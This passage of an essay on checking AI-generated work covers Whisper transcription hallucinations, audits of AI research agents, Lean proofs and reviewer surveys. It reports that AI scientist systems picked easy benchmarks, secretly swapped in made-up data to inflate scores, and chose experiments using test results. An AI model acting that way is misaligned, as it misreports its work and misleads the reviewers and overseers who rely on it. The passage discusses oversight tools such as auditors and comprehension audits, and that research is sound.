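S, I and D are the numbers of substituted, inserted and deleted words, and N is the number of words actually spoken. Suppose a patient speaks 100 words. A transcript that drops five instances of "the" has an error rate of 5%, and so does one whose only error is adding the words "I stopped taking my insulin". Mei and colleagues found word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for other speakers in all six commercial services they tested, although the transcripts date from October 2023.

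Whisper is still widely used, and the problem persists. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested several versions on audio without speech, where the correct transcript is empty. Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of quiet room noise and for 97% of 600 music clips. These rates look far worse than 1.4% because they cover only audio without speech. The test also left out the separate voice detector that many products run first.

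A simple remedy is to train the recogniser on more audio without speech, so that it learns to write nothing. Zolkepli tested models that other developers had trained this way and found that the one that wrote the least when there was no speech also missed a lot of real speech. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both audio without speech and clips in which someone actually says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching".

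| Model | Wrote words over room noise | Recovered phrases that someone really spoke |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| Quietest existing retrained version | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version | 2.4% | 82.7% |

Despite the improvement, Zolkepli's best version still wrote words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without voices. The middle row shows the risk of judging transcripts by how clean they look, because a system that deletes speech leaves no strange sentence for a reader to notice.

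Newer recognisers have the problem too. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three strong recent systems wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise, while the paper's own system did so for 4.5%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper's internal activity contains a signal that distinguishes these cases. Adjusting that activity cut the hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3% for large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. The same signal might help mark passages that a person should replay. None of these experiments measured how often human reviewers would notice the errors.

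In October 2024, the Associated Press reported on Nabla's medical transcription tool, which is based on Whisper and adapted to medical language. More than 30,000 clinicians had started using the tool, and it had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits, according to the AP story carried by ABC News, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. Nabla said it was addressing the invented text. But the tool erased the original audio, for what Nabla called "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare a transcript with what was said. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth", said William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, quoted in Futurism's *Generative AI and medical documents. What could go wrong?*

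Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had advised against using Whisper where mistakes could seriously affect decisions. One transcript in the same investigation contained a nonexistent medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics". A clinician would probably notice that, but an invented dose of a common medicine would be much harder to spot.

Those facts about Nabla date from 2024 and may no longer hold, and Kuhn noted that medical scribes differ in whether they store the audio. The figures for Whisper can't be applied to these products, which may use other recognisers, voice detectors and further checks. But whatever the error rate, deleting the recording removes the best evidence for finding the remaining errors.

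### When looking or listening is enough

A game designer who wants a gloomy forest can judge the picture by looking at it, and a producer can judge a bass sound by listening. For this kind of work, plans, labels and synthesizer settings mostly make repairs easier, though people can lose sight of their own requirements, as the marketing manager did with the missing clay style.

Sometimes a pixel comparison is the right check. One GenTune participant said that clients often want everything outside the requested change to stay identical. If the tool repaints only one region, the comparison should show no differences elsewhere, which a computer can quickly confirm.

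Looking at a flowchart or bar chart isn't enough to tell whether its arrows or bars are correct. reComposer accepts a chart specification, a small text file that a program can turn into an exact chart. But an image model then redraws the chart in the chosen style, and the final bars may no longer match the data. It is safer to publish the exact chart and use the image model only for the decoration around it. If the redrawn version is essential, someone should compare it with the exact one, bar by bar.

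For clinical notes, the recording matters most when the clinician's memory is poor or the error is plausible. Suppose a note contains six statements about medicines and doses, each linked to ten seconds of audio. Replaying all six clips takes a minute and would catch an invented dose, provided the links lead to the right moments. It wouldn't catch an allergy that the patient mentioned but the note left out, because a missing statement has no link. To find the omission, someone would have to replay the whole appointment, read a separate full transcript that might have the same gap, or ask the patient.

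## Audits and cases in science: logs, experiments and machine-checked proofs

An AI-written research paper can mislead by leaving things out, as a clinical note can. Suppose an AI system tries twenty versions of a method and writes up only the one that scored best. Every sentence in the paper may be accurate, but the method will look better than it is, because the best of twenty results is partly luck. A reader would need the system's log to find out about the other nineteen.

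### An AI auditor with and without the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, audited Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that come up with a research idea, write and run the code, and write the paper. Both work on machine learning, so their experiments run entirely on computers.

Luo and colleagues invented a task that neither system could have seen in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, labelled as accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule. The rule might be that a row must have exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The AI system has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled rows, then report how well the program does on separate test rows. The researchers used versions of this task to look for four faults.

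The first was choosing easy benchmarks. They offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty under random names, listed a supposed record score for each, and told the system to pick four. In 82% of the runs in which Agent Laboratory picked any, it took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 leaned towards easy datasets. The easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when it couldn't see the record scores.

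The second was using the test rows during training. Luo and colleagues secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test rows the wrong label, so a program that had learned the true rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had swapped the dataset for a smaller sample or made-up data rather than training on the test rows, and its papers sometimes didn't mention the swap. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

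The third was reporting whichever score looked better. Neither system seemed to do this, though their choices were often arbitrary. When the instructions listed two equally valid scores, their order alone could determine whether Agent Laboratory reported one or both.

Both systems did have the fourth fault, the one in the example of the twenty versions. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A careful researcher wouldn't use test scores to choose between experiments. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results in 49% of trials, up from none. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

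Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these faults as an auditor. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of them faulty, given either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code. Its overall accuracy was 51% with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% with all three. The results don't show how well a human reviewer would do.

| Fault | Faulty projects missed, paper alone | Missed with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, paper alone | Flagged with logs and code |
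|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 33% | 13% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 53% | 17% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of score | 58% | 24% | 44% | 29% |
| Only the best run reported | 68% | 33% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 53% | 22% | 44% | 30% |

The false alarms would be a nuisance in practice, because fewer than half of real projects may have a given fault. If one in ten did, only about 22% of the projects this auditor flagged would be faulty, even when it had the logs and code. A clean verdict would be more useful, because it would lower the chance of a fault from 10% to about 3%. If the auditor had only the paper, a clean verdict would leave the chance at almost 10%.

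This is some of the best evidence that artifacts help a judge outside ordinary software, since the judge and the kinds of project stayed the same. It also fits the cost model's prediction that a process record helps when the error is in the process. A log of every run shows whether the system reported only the best one, and the code shows whether test data entered the training. But the comparison in the table always adds logs and code together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

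The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Some faults were rare or absent in the real projects, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand. For example, to create a project that trained on test data, they changed the code and then edited the log to match. They don't mention changing the finished paper. If it stayed the same, an auditor who saw only the paper had no evidence of the fault and could only score near chance. A hand-edited log also records the fault accurately, which a real system's log might not.

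Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated paper. That seems sensible even if the true benefit is smaller than 23 points, because these systems produce both anyway and submitting them takes almost no extra work.

### Experiments outside the computer

A log from a biology laboratory is harder to act on than a log of machine-learning runs. Suppose a robot mixes a new protein with its target in 96 small wells and records every volume, temperature and reading. A reviewer can recalculate the result from the readings and catch an arithmetic mistake. But if one of the chemicals had degraded, the log might look the same, and somebody would have to repeat the experiment with fresh material to find out.

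Testing a claim in a laboratory can take much longer than producing it. Anthropic had Claude design small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes one setup in which the models worked for 48 hours. Laboratory testing of such designs still takes weeks, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, so the evidence of binding didn't come from the models that designed them. A complete log of the 48 hours couldn't have replaced the laboratory tests, because binding depends on the physical protein and its target, which the log doesn't contain.

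Researchers can make physical checks easier by choosing what to study. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is hard, and so is verifying it, since there is no right answer. Jiao's team therefore had GPT-5 design experiments around a jellyfish protein that glows green. Ginkgo Bioworks ran them in an automated laboratory, where the glow gave a quick and unambiguous signal, much like a test in software. But most biological questions have no such signal, and studying only those that do would leave out a good deal of medicine.

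### Where the enzyme finding came from

Checking that a scientific claim is true may not show how it was reached, which matters when the claim is partly about what an AI can do. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced that Claude had made a discovery in DNA data "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search, in which about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template, and picked out 3,500 candidate systems. They then wrote reports on the 20 that looked most interesting, few enough for a person to read. One of these systems, which Anthropic named ART, comes from viruses that infect bacteria. It combines an enzyme that earlier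 studies had identified with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

People in Anthropic's laboratory found that the repeats turn into separate short RNA molecules when the virus infects a bacterium. This suggests that the virus uses them for something, but nobody knows what. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota pointed out that the results don't demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism.

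The dispute is about who found ART and how. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had been studying the system for four years, often using Claude. His private Claude account held dissertation drafts and unpublished analyses. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported for CNN that Mestre considers his finding and Claude's "essentially the same finding". Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In a New York Times article that The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude doesn't train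 on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team can't access them.

These claims need different kinds of evidence, some of which only one side holds.

| Question | Evidence that would help | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Do the repeats exist? | The DNA sequences | Little, for anyone who has them |
| What does ART do? | Further laboratory experiments | Slow, and may need several ideas about its function |
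| How much did people steer the search? | Instructions and transcripts from every attempt | A transcript of one successful search can't show earlier attempts |
| Did the Copenhagen work reach the model? | Records of training data and of access to accounts | Anthropic holds them |
| Did Mestre see the pattern first? | Dated drafts and analyses | They are unpublished |

Anthropic has offered evidence on the third question. In October, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues reported in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that session transcripts show Claude looking directly at the DNA and recognising the unusual repeats. They also link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. If those signals respond to repeats in general, Claude could have noticed this array without having seen it before, which makes an independent discovery more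 plausible.

However, a transcript covers only the session itself. It can show that nobody told Claude about the repeats during the search, but not what the model had learned in training or what people had decided beforehand. Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases as the family to search, and Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. This background doesn't make the finding less real, but it does affect how much another laboratory should expect from 950 agents and a short prompt.

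Mestre's account is just as hard for an outsider to check until the drafts are public. An independent examiner could compare the dated drafts with Anthropic's transcripts and access records without publishing any of them. This comparison would probably settle who saw the pattern first, and perhaps whether the biology team had seen the drafts. It would be harder to determine whether a trained model absorbed something from a particular document, and the best evidence would be a reliable record of the training data.

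### What Lean checks

Mathematicians have gone furthest in building an artifact that makes a result easy to verify. Lean is a language in which a person or an AI writes definitions, statements and proofs, together with a program that checks the proofs. Here is a small theorem, which says that two even numbers add up to an even number:

```
theorem even_sum (a b k m : ℕ)
    (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
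    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The names `ha` and `hb` label the assumptions that a is twice some number k and b is twice some number m. The last line is the proof, in which Lean rewrites the claim using three facts in turn.

| Fact used | What is left to prove |
|---|---|
| None yet | a + b = 2(k + m) |
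| `ha`, which replaces a with 2k | 2k + b = 2(k + m) |
| `hb`, which replaces b with 2m | 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) |
| `Nat.mul_add`, which multiplies out the bracket | 2k + 2m = 2k + 2m |

The two sides are now identical, so Lean accepts the proof. Without `hb`, the sides wouldn't match and Lean would report an error. The third fact is a theorem that Lean has already checked.

Proofs of famous conjectures are much longer, but Lean checks them in the same way. It expands the author's instructions into a fully detailed proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel rejects a wrong step whether the author is a brilliant mathematician or a careless model. Checking with the kernel avoids the loss of independence that occurs when one AI reviews another's code. A proof about pairs of even numbers also covers every pair, not just a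 sample.

An author can still leave a gap by writing `sorry` in place of a proof or by adding an unproved assumption. Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on, so a reader can find such gaps in seconds.

Until recently, the main drawback was that writing a formal proof could take experts years. AI has changed this quickly. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the proof was ready on 18 October 2026 and its Lean version a day later.

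### What a checked proof leaves to people

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to decide whether that statement means what people think it means. That judgment can be wrong even in easy cases.

Suppose the librarian wants a guarantee that the library's program never produces a negative late fee. An AI writes the fee in Lean as `25 * (returned - due)`, using natural numbers for the two dates, and proves that it is never below zero. The proof takes one line, because Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to the library's real program, which uses ordinary integers and calculates a fee of minus 50 cents when a borrower returns a book two days early.

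Reading the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof, though the expertise needed depends on the subject. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, and so almost certainly impractical in general. Specialists had worked with the conjecture for years, so they could compare the Lean statement with one they already knew.

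OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, released on 26 October, needed more interpretation. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it successfully for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. The AI proof establishes that the pure theory, without matter, is well defined in four dimensions. Lean can check each step, but not whether the formal definition of a well-defined quantum theory is the one that physicists and mathematicians care about.

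A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The proof covers half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open, Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted a Yang–Mills proof might easily have thought the whole problem was solved.

The committee also considered credit, which no proof checker covers. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, says that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Lean can list every theorem a proof uses, but a mathematical strategy can come from a paper whose theorems never appear in the file. As with the enzyme, the evidence that the result was right didn't establish where it came from, but this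 time the mathematicians could settle whether it was right without first settling the credit.

People also read proofs to learn from them. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, as saying that the AI proof introduces a completely new construction. Other researchers may be able to use that construction on other problems, but only after somebody understands why it works. The kernel's acceptance of the proof doesn't help anyone understand this, and a proof that an AI has broken into thousands of tiny steps can be harder to learn from than a good two-page sketch.

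The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, its experimental rules require each submission to have a video in which an author explains the work. The rules also limit each author to five papers and make submissions public, with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as for either of the two previous editions.

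A video serves a different purpose from a Lean file. It helps a reviewer decide whether a paper contains an idea worth learning, and it puts a named person's reputation behind the explanation. It is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse an AI-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a stricter proposal from a group of theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

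### Testing whether people understand the research

This problem is more urgent for the companies that build AI, because AI does a growing share of their research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of its research and development, where leading means completing most of a task while a person supervises and approves. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In such cases the source text, diffs and logs exist, but people no longer read them.

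A comprehension audit would work roughly as follows. Suppose a team has accepted an AI-written change to the way a model trains.

1. An independent auditor with expert knowledge selects the change and studies its code, experiments and records without telling the team.
2. The team receives short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, too little time to learn the work from scratch.
3. The auditor asks what the change does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, then follows up on the answers. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer.
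4. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, nothing that depends on the change may go into use until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures suspend the unit's right to release anything.

Someone must be able to answer each important question, but no one has to know everything. Nobody needs to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can. Bodkin and colleagues also want to protect staff from punishment for a failed audit, so that they admit what they don't know.

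They don't propose auditing everything. If a fraction f of randomly chosen audits would end in failure, the chance that n audits find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A 99% chance of finding at least one gap takes 17 audits if f is 25% and 90 if f is 5%. The fraction f also depends on the auditor's ability to notice a gap. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their work but auditors notice only half of those cases, f is 12.5%, and a 99% chance takes 35 audits instead of 17.

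Bodkin and colleagues support their concern with figures from 224 organisations that publish AI-related code on GitHub. By June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level, before coding agents were common, on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. These figures are weaker evidence of inattention than they look, because regular contributors with signs of AI use also submitted about three times as much code as before. At 36% of the earlier comment rate, that much code would receive roughly as many comments in total, so reviewers may be working as hard as before while each line gets less attention. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different groups. Comment counts also don't measure understanding, since a reviewer who fully understands a change may have nothing to say about it.

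How much understanding should matter is debatable. A person can be justified in accepting one of the Lean proofs without following a single step. At least for correctness, this is a counterexample to Bodkin and colleagues' claim that approving AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless. They do allow for such cases, because they object to relying on AI review without proof that it is adequate. Nobody has such a proof for a change to a model's training. Where no test can settle whether a change is safe, someone who understands the change is more likely to notice a problem.

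A team can understand its work and still be wrong. The proposed rubric doesn't count an error of scientific judgement as a comprehension failure, so a team that can explain its mistaken experiment in detail should pass. The audit tests whether someone is competent to judge the work, but someone still has to judge it. The prospect of an audit may also lead teams to check AI work more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues expect this effect, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions were more careful in checking automated advice.

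An audit is much harder to fake than the STOC video, but also much more expensive. In the proposed pilot, 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or around 45 hours each. At that rate, auditing all 1,665 STOC submissions would take roughly 75,000 hours. A leading AI company could easily afford a few dozen audits a year, but auditors who depend on that company for access or income may hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues recognize this risk and would prefer mandatory audits by auditors the company doesn't choose.

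Nobody has tried the method yet. In the pilot, two auditors would grade each team separately, and the organisers would want them to agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement would show that the rubric is clear, but both auditors could still be fooled. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, either the staff understand their work or the audit can't detect when they don't. The pilot could help tell these apart by including a few volunteers who have had only a day to study somebody else's project, without telling the auditors who they are. If the volunteers passed as often as the people responsible for the work, a pass would be very weak evidence that staff understand their work.

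## Surveys: how far people trust and check AI work in each field

A survey can reach hundreds of people for far less money than a comprehension audit, but it records only what they say about themselves, and its results often mix three things.

Suppose a librarian says they don't trust AI writing. That is stated trust. They might still put an AI-written paragraph in the newsletter, which is acceptance. Looking up its figures first would be checking, which they might or might not do.

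How much people trust AI work can easily be a poor guide to how much they check it. Suppose a programmer thinks that 30% of an AI's edits to a manual contain a mistake, but each mistake takes only five minutes to fix. A five-minute check that catches every mistake would save 1.5 minutes of fixing on average, so it isn't worth doing. Now suppose the programmer thinks that only 2% of the AI's changes to the login system contain a mistake, but each would take 1,000 minutes to fix. A ten-minute check that catches every mistake would save 20 minutes on average. A sensible programmer would therefore check the login changes but not the manual edits, despite trusting the login changes more.

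### Scientists, creative workers and everyone else

*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes 1,250 interviews about AI at work. The interviewees were 125 scientists, 125 people in creative jobs (nearly half of them writers) and 1,000 people from the general workforce. Claude ran the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes.

Trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the interviews with scientists. Some of them objected to the effort of finding errors as much as to the errors themselves. One mathematician said checking the AI's output took up the time the AI had saved. The scientists mostly used AI for reading literature, coding and writing, not for hypotheses or experiments.

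All 125 creative workers said they wanted to stay in control of their work. This doesn't necessarily mean they distrust AI, because a novelist could think an AI's chapter was flawless and still not want it in the book. Many also admitted that the AI made some of the creative decisions anyway. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas.

The scientists may have talked more about trust than the creative workers did because Claude asked them about it. Claude's goal for the scientists explicitly mentioned trust levels and barriers to adoption, while its goal for the creative workers mentioned the effect of AI on their work and the future relationship between AI and human creativity. This difference makes it harder to conclude that scientists worry about reliability and artists about control.

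Anthropic recruited the participants through crowdwork platforms, where people do small paid tasks online. All of them also had another main job, but they may be more comfortable with AI than their colleagues are. An AI tool sorted the transcripts into themes and counted them, so the 79% also depends on how it classified each conversation.

One part of the analysis allows a fairer comparison because it rated how strongly people in different professions expressed emotions such as trust, worry and satisfaction. Trust was low in every creative discipline and fairly low in every scientific field. Worry differed more, with creative workers expressing a lot and scientists relatively little.

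Anthropic also compared what people said in interviews with how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role as helping them with a task, and 35% as doing the task for them. In an analysis of Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. The gap may exist because the two groups were made up of different people, or because users rework answers after the chat ends. But people may also describe their work with AI as more collaborative than it is, which would be a problem for every survey about checking.

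### The same reviewers on human and AI code

Surveys of programmers allow a cleaner comparison, because the same person can answer the same question about human work and AI work. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who had experience reviewing code. Almost four in five had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

Respondents rated how likely they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the project's automated checks. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

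| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79% | 62% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12% | 11% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Login or other security code | 8% | 5% |

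Reviewers were less willing to accept every type of change from an AI than from a person. The differences in the last three rows look small because hardly anyone would accept those changes from a person either, but the full five-point ratings were lower for AI there too. The largest gap was for reorganised code. Reorganising code is supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, but tests can confirm this only for the inputs they cover. A reviewer who knows the programmer may trust that it also holds for other inputs.

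The type of change mattered more than who wrote it. For human authors, willingness fell by 78 percentage points between cleanup and security code, while the largest gap between human and AI authors was 33 points. That 33-point gap probably overstates the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and asked about additional human explanation, which may have prompted people to want some. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper limits.

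The respondents may also be unusual. The researchers collected almost 3,900 public email addresses and advertised the survey on LinkedIn, so those who answered are probably a small, self-selected group.

### Less trust, but not more checking

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers from what appears to be the same sample, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. However, the second paper covers trust and checking separately.

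Before looking at a change in detail, 53% of reviewers said they had high or very high trust in code written by a person, compared with 16% for code written by AI. About a third trusted AI code at least as much as human code.

Yet they didn't report more kinds of checking. When the logic was complicated, they used an average of 3.0 methods for human code and 2.9 for AI code. What changed was the choice of methods:

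- **Tests.** The share who would run or inspect tests rose from 52% to 65%.
- **Rewriting.** The share who would rewrite part of the logic themselves rose from 11% to 21%.
- **Asking.** The share who would ask for clarification fell from 71% to 50%, perhaps because the person who prompted the AI often can't explain the code.

Reviewers used tests more on AI code than on human code but relied on them less. When asked what most often convinces them that they have verified a change enough, 41% chose tests of the risky behaviour for human code, but only 24% did for AI code. The share who chose their own reasoning through the critical cases was 29% for human code and 55% for AI code. Some respondents explained that AI-written tests can be shallow or repeat the mistake in the code. Relying less on tests is reasonable when one model writes both the code and the tests, because the tests are no longer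 an independent check.

The answers aren't fully consistent, though. Reviewers were more likely to say their own reasoning would be decisive for AI code than for human code, but less likely to say they would trace the code through in their heads (46% for AI code, 56% for human code). They may do this reasoning while running tests or rewriting code, or they may have given the answers they think a careful reviewer should give.

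Reviewers also wanted different material with an AI change. A statement of the change's purpose was still the most popular choice, but fewer people picked it for AI code than for human code. The share who wanted a summary of which parts the AI had written rose from 12% to 36%. This summary is a process record, so by the earlier argument it may help reviewers decide where to look but can't show that the code is right.

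### What happens to the pull requests

Reviewers say they distrust AI code, but labelling a revision as the work of an AI rather than a person had no clear effect on whether 385 developers accepted it, according to Rahman and colleagues' description of an experiment by Singh and colleagues. The developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. In an earlier experiment, 37 students accepted work slightly less often when it was labelled as a machine's.

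The two results can be consistent with the survey. A reviewer who imagines an AI pull request may picture a sprawling change from a stranger who can't explain it, whereas in an experiment the code is the same and only the label differs. If so, reviewers distrust AI authorship less than the things that usually come with it, such as sprawling changes and unfamiliar contributors who can't explain them.

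Unlike surveys, GitHub records show what people did. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones and discussed them less. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human pull requests.

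That looks like people learning to check, but the records can also be read another way. For 40% of agent pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if we count that developer as an independent reviewer, but less if we count them as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study that found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers commenting less and approving more over time.

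Programmers say they trust AI code less, while projects merge it faster. The survey and the records cover different people and projects, and agents may get simpler tasks, but stated distrust still doesn't show that anyone is checking the code carefully.

### Turning rules into checks

Some teams are trying to reduce how much they need to trust either the AI or the reviewer. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners about this and also surveyed 50 former computer science students from their institution. One interviewee estimated that reviewing an AI's work by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it.

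The interviewees described three layers of supervision. For the library program, they might work like this:

1. **Instructions.** A file tells the agent that the program stores money in whole cents and charges nothing on the due date.
2. **Automatic checks.** The build, which assembles the program, fails if a test finds a fee on the due date or if new code stores money as a fraction.
3. **A person.** Someone decides whether the new design makes sense and whether the staff could repair it if it failed.

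The second layer is the most useful for checking, because the agent can ignore an instruction but can't easily get past a failing build. One interviewee said any rule that matters must be enforced automatically. Another kept strict conventions in the build because enforcing them took no effort.

They wanted more human understanding when the stakes were higher. It might be acceptable for nobody to understand the individual lines of a short-lived prototype, but someone should understand every statement in a change that moves a live database.

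These accounts show how a team might organise its checks, but five people are too few to show how common the practice is. In the survey, 13 of the 50 respondents used instruction files, and 23 wanted help with standards for reviewing AI code. One researcher coded the interviews, though four of the interviewees later discussed and corrected the findings.

### Scientists who run the code and look

Scientists who write code could use all the artifacts that programmers have, but they seem to use few of them to check AI work. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from researchers, most of them at American universities. Each account described one recent task, how the researcher used AI for it, and how they decided whether the result was acceptable.

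The table gives shares of the 506 accounts that were clear enough to classify. Many mentioned more than one method.

| How the researcher judged the result | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart or other picture | 16.2% |
| Compared it with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Had another person review it | 2.0% |

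These figures are minimums, because someone who wrote "I ran it" may have done much more. O'Brien and colleagues also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the account clearly described a set of tests. Still, the gap between these figures and the researchers' general habits is large. In the same survey, 29% said they regularly used unit tests, which check small parts of a program, and 34% said the same of code review.

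Running code can be a strong or a weak check. One researcher made two small data files with obvious right answers and ran the AI's code on them. Others only checked that an error message had gone away, but a program can stop crashing and still give the wrong answer. In 31 of the 88 accounts of fixing bugs, running the code was the only check mentioned.

Just over half of the people who used AI to make a chart judged it by looking at it, and some considered charts self-validating. Looking is a sensible way to check whether the AI made the lines thicker, as requested. But if the librarian asks for a chart of late returns and the AI's code accidentally leaves out DVDs, the chart could look perfect, and the mistake would be visible only in the code or the data.

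Researchers were more confident in judging AI output when the task was making a chart, and less confident when it was fixing a bug. But their confidence wasn't reliably linked to which checking methods they reported or how many they used. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). Neither correlation is large, and short written accounts are a crude measure of checking, so the study could have missed a real link between checking and confidence. Still, we can learn little about how researchers checked code from how sure they say they are that it's right.

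The accounts date from July and August 2025, when most of these researchers used ChatGPT and few used agents. An agent can now write and run tests by itself, so the 2.8% figure is probably out of date. The researcher would still have to judge whether the agent had tested the right thing.

### Approving each step

People who are required to approve each step may not want to check it. *Usable Is Not Enough* reports a survey of 63 people who spent about 15 minutes with CoSLR, a system that helps researchers review the literature on a topic. Its agents draft the research questions, the search terms and the final report. A person has to approve the search, the choice of papers and the report, but can approve each with a single confirmation.

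Participants rated how much they trusted the generated summaries and reports without additional human checking. The average was 3.02 out of 5, with 35% giving a 4 or 5 and 30% a 1 or 2. Those who expected to save more time tended to trust the output more. About 70% wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand, so people can trust unchecked output and still want more control.

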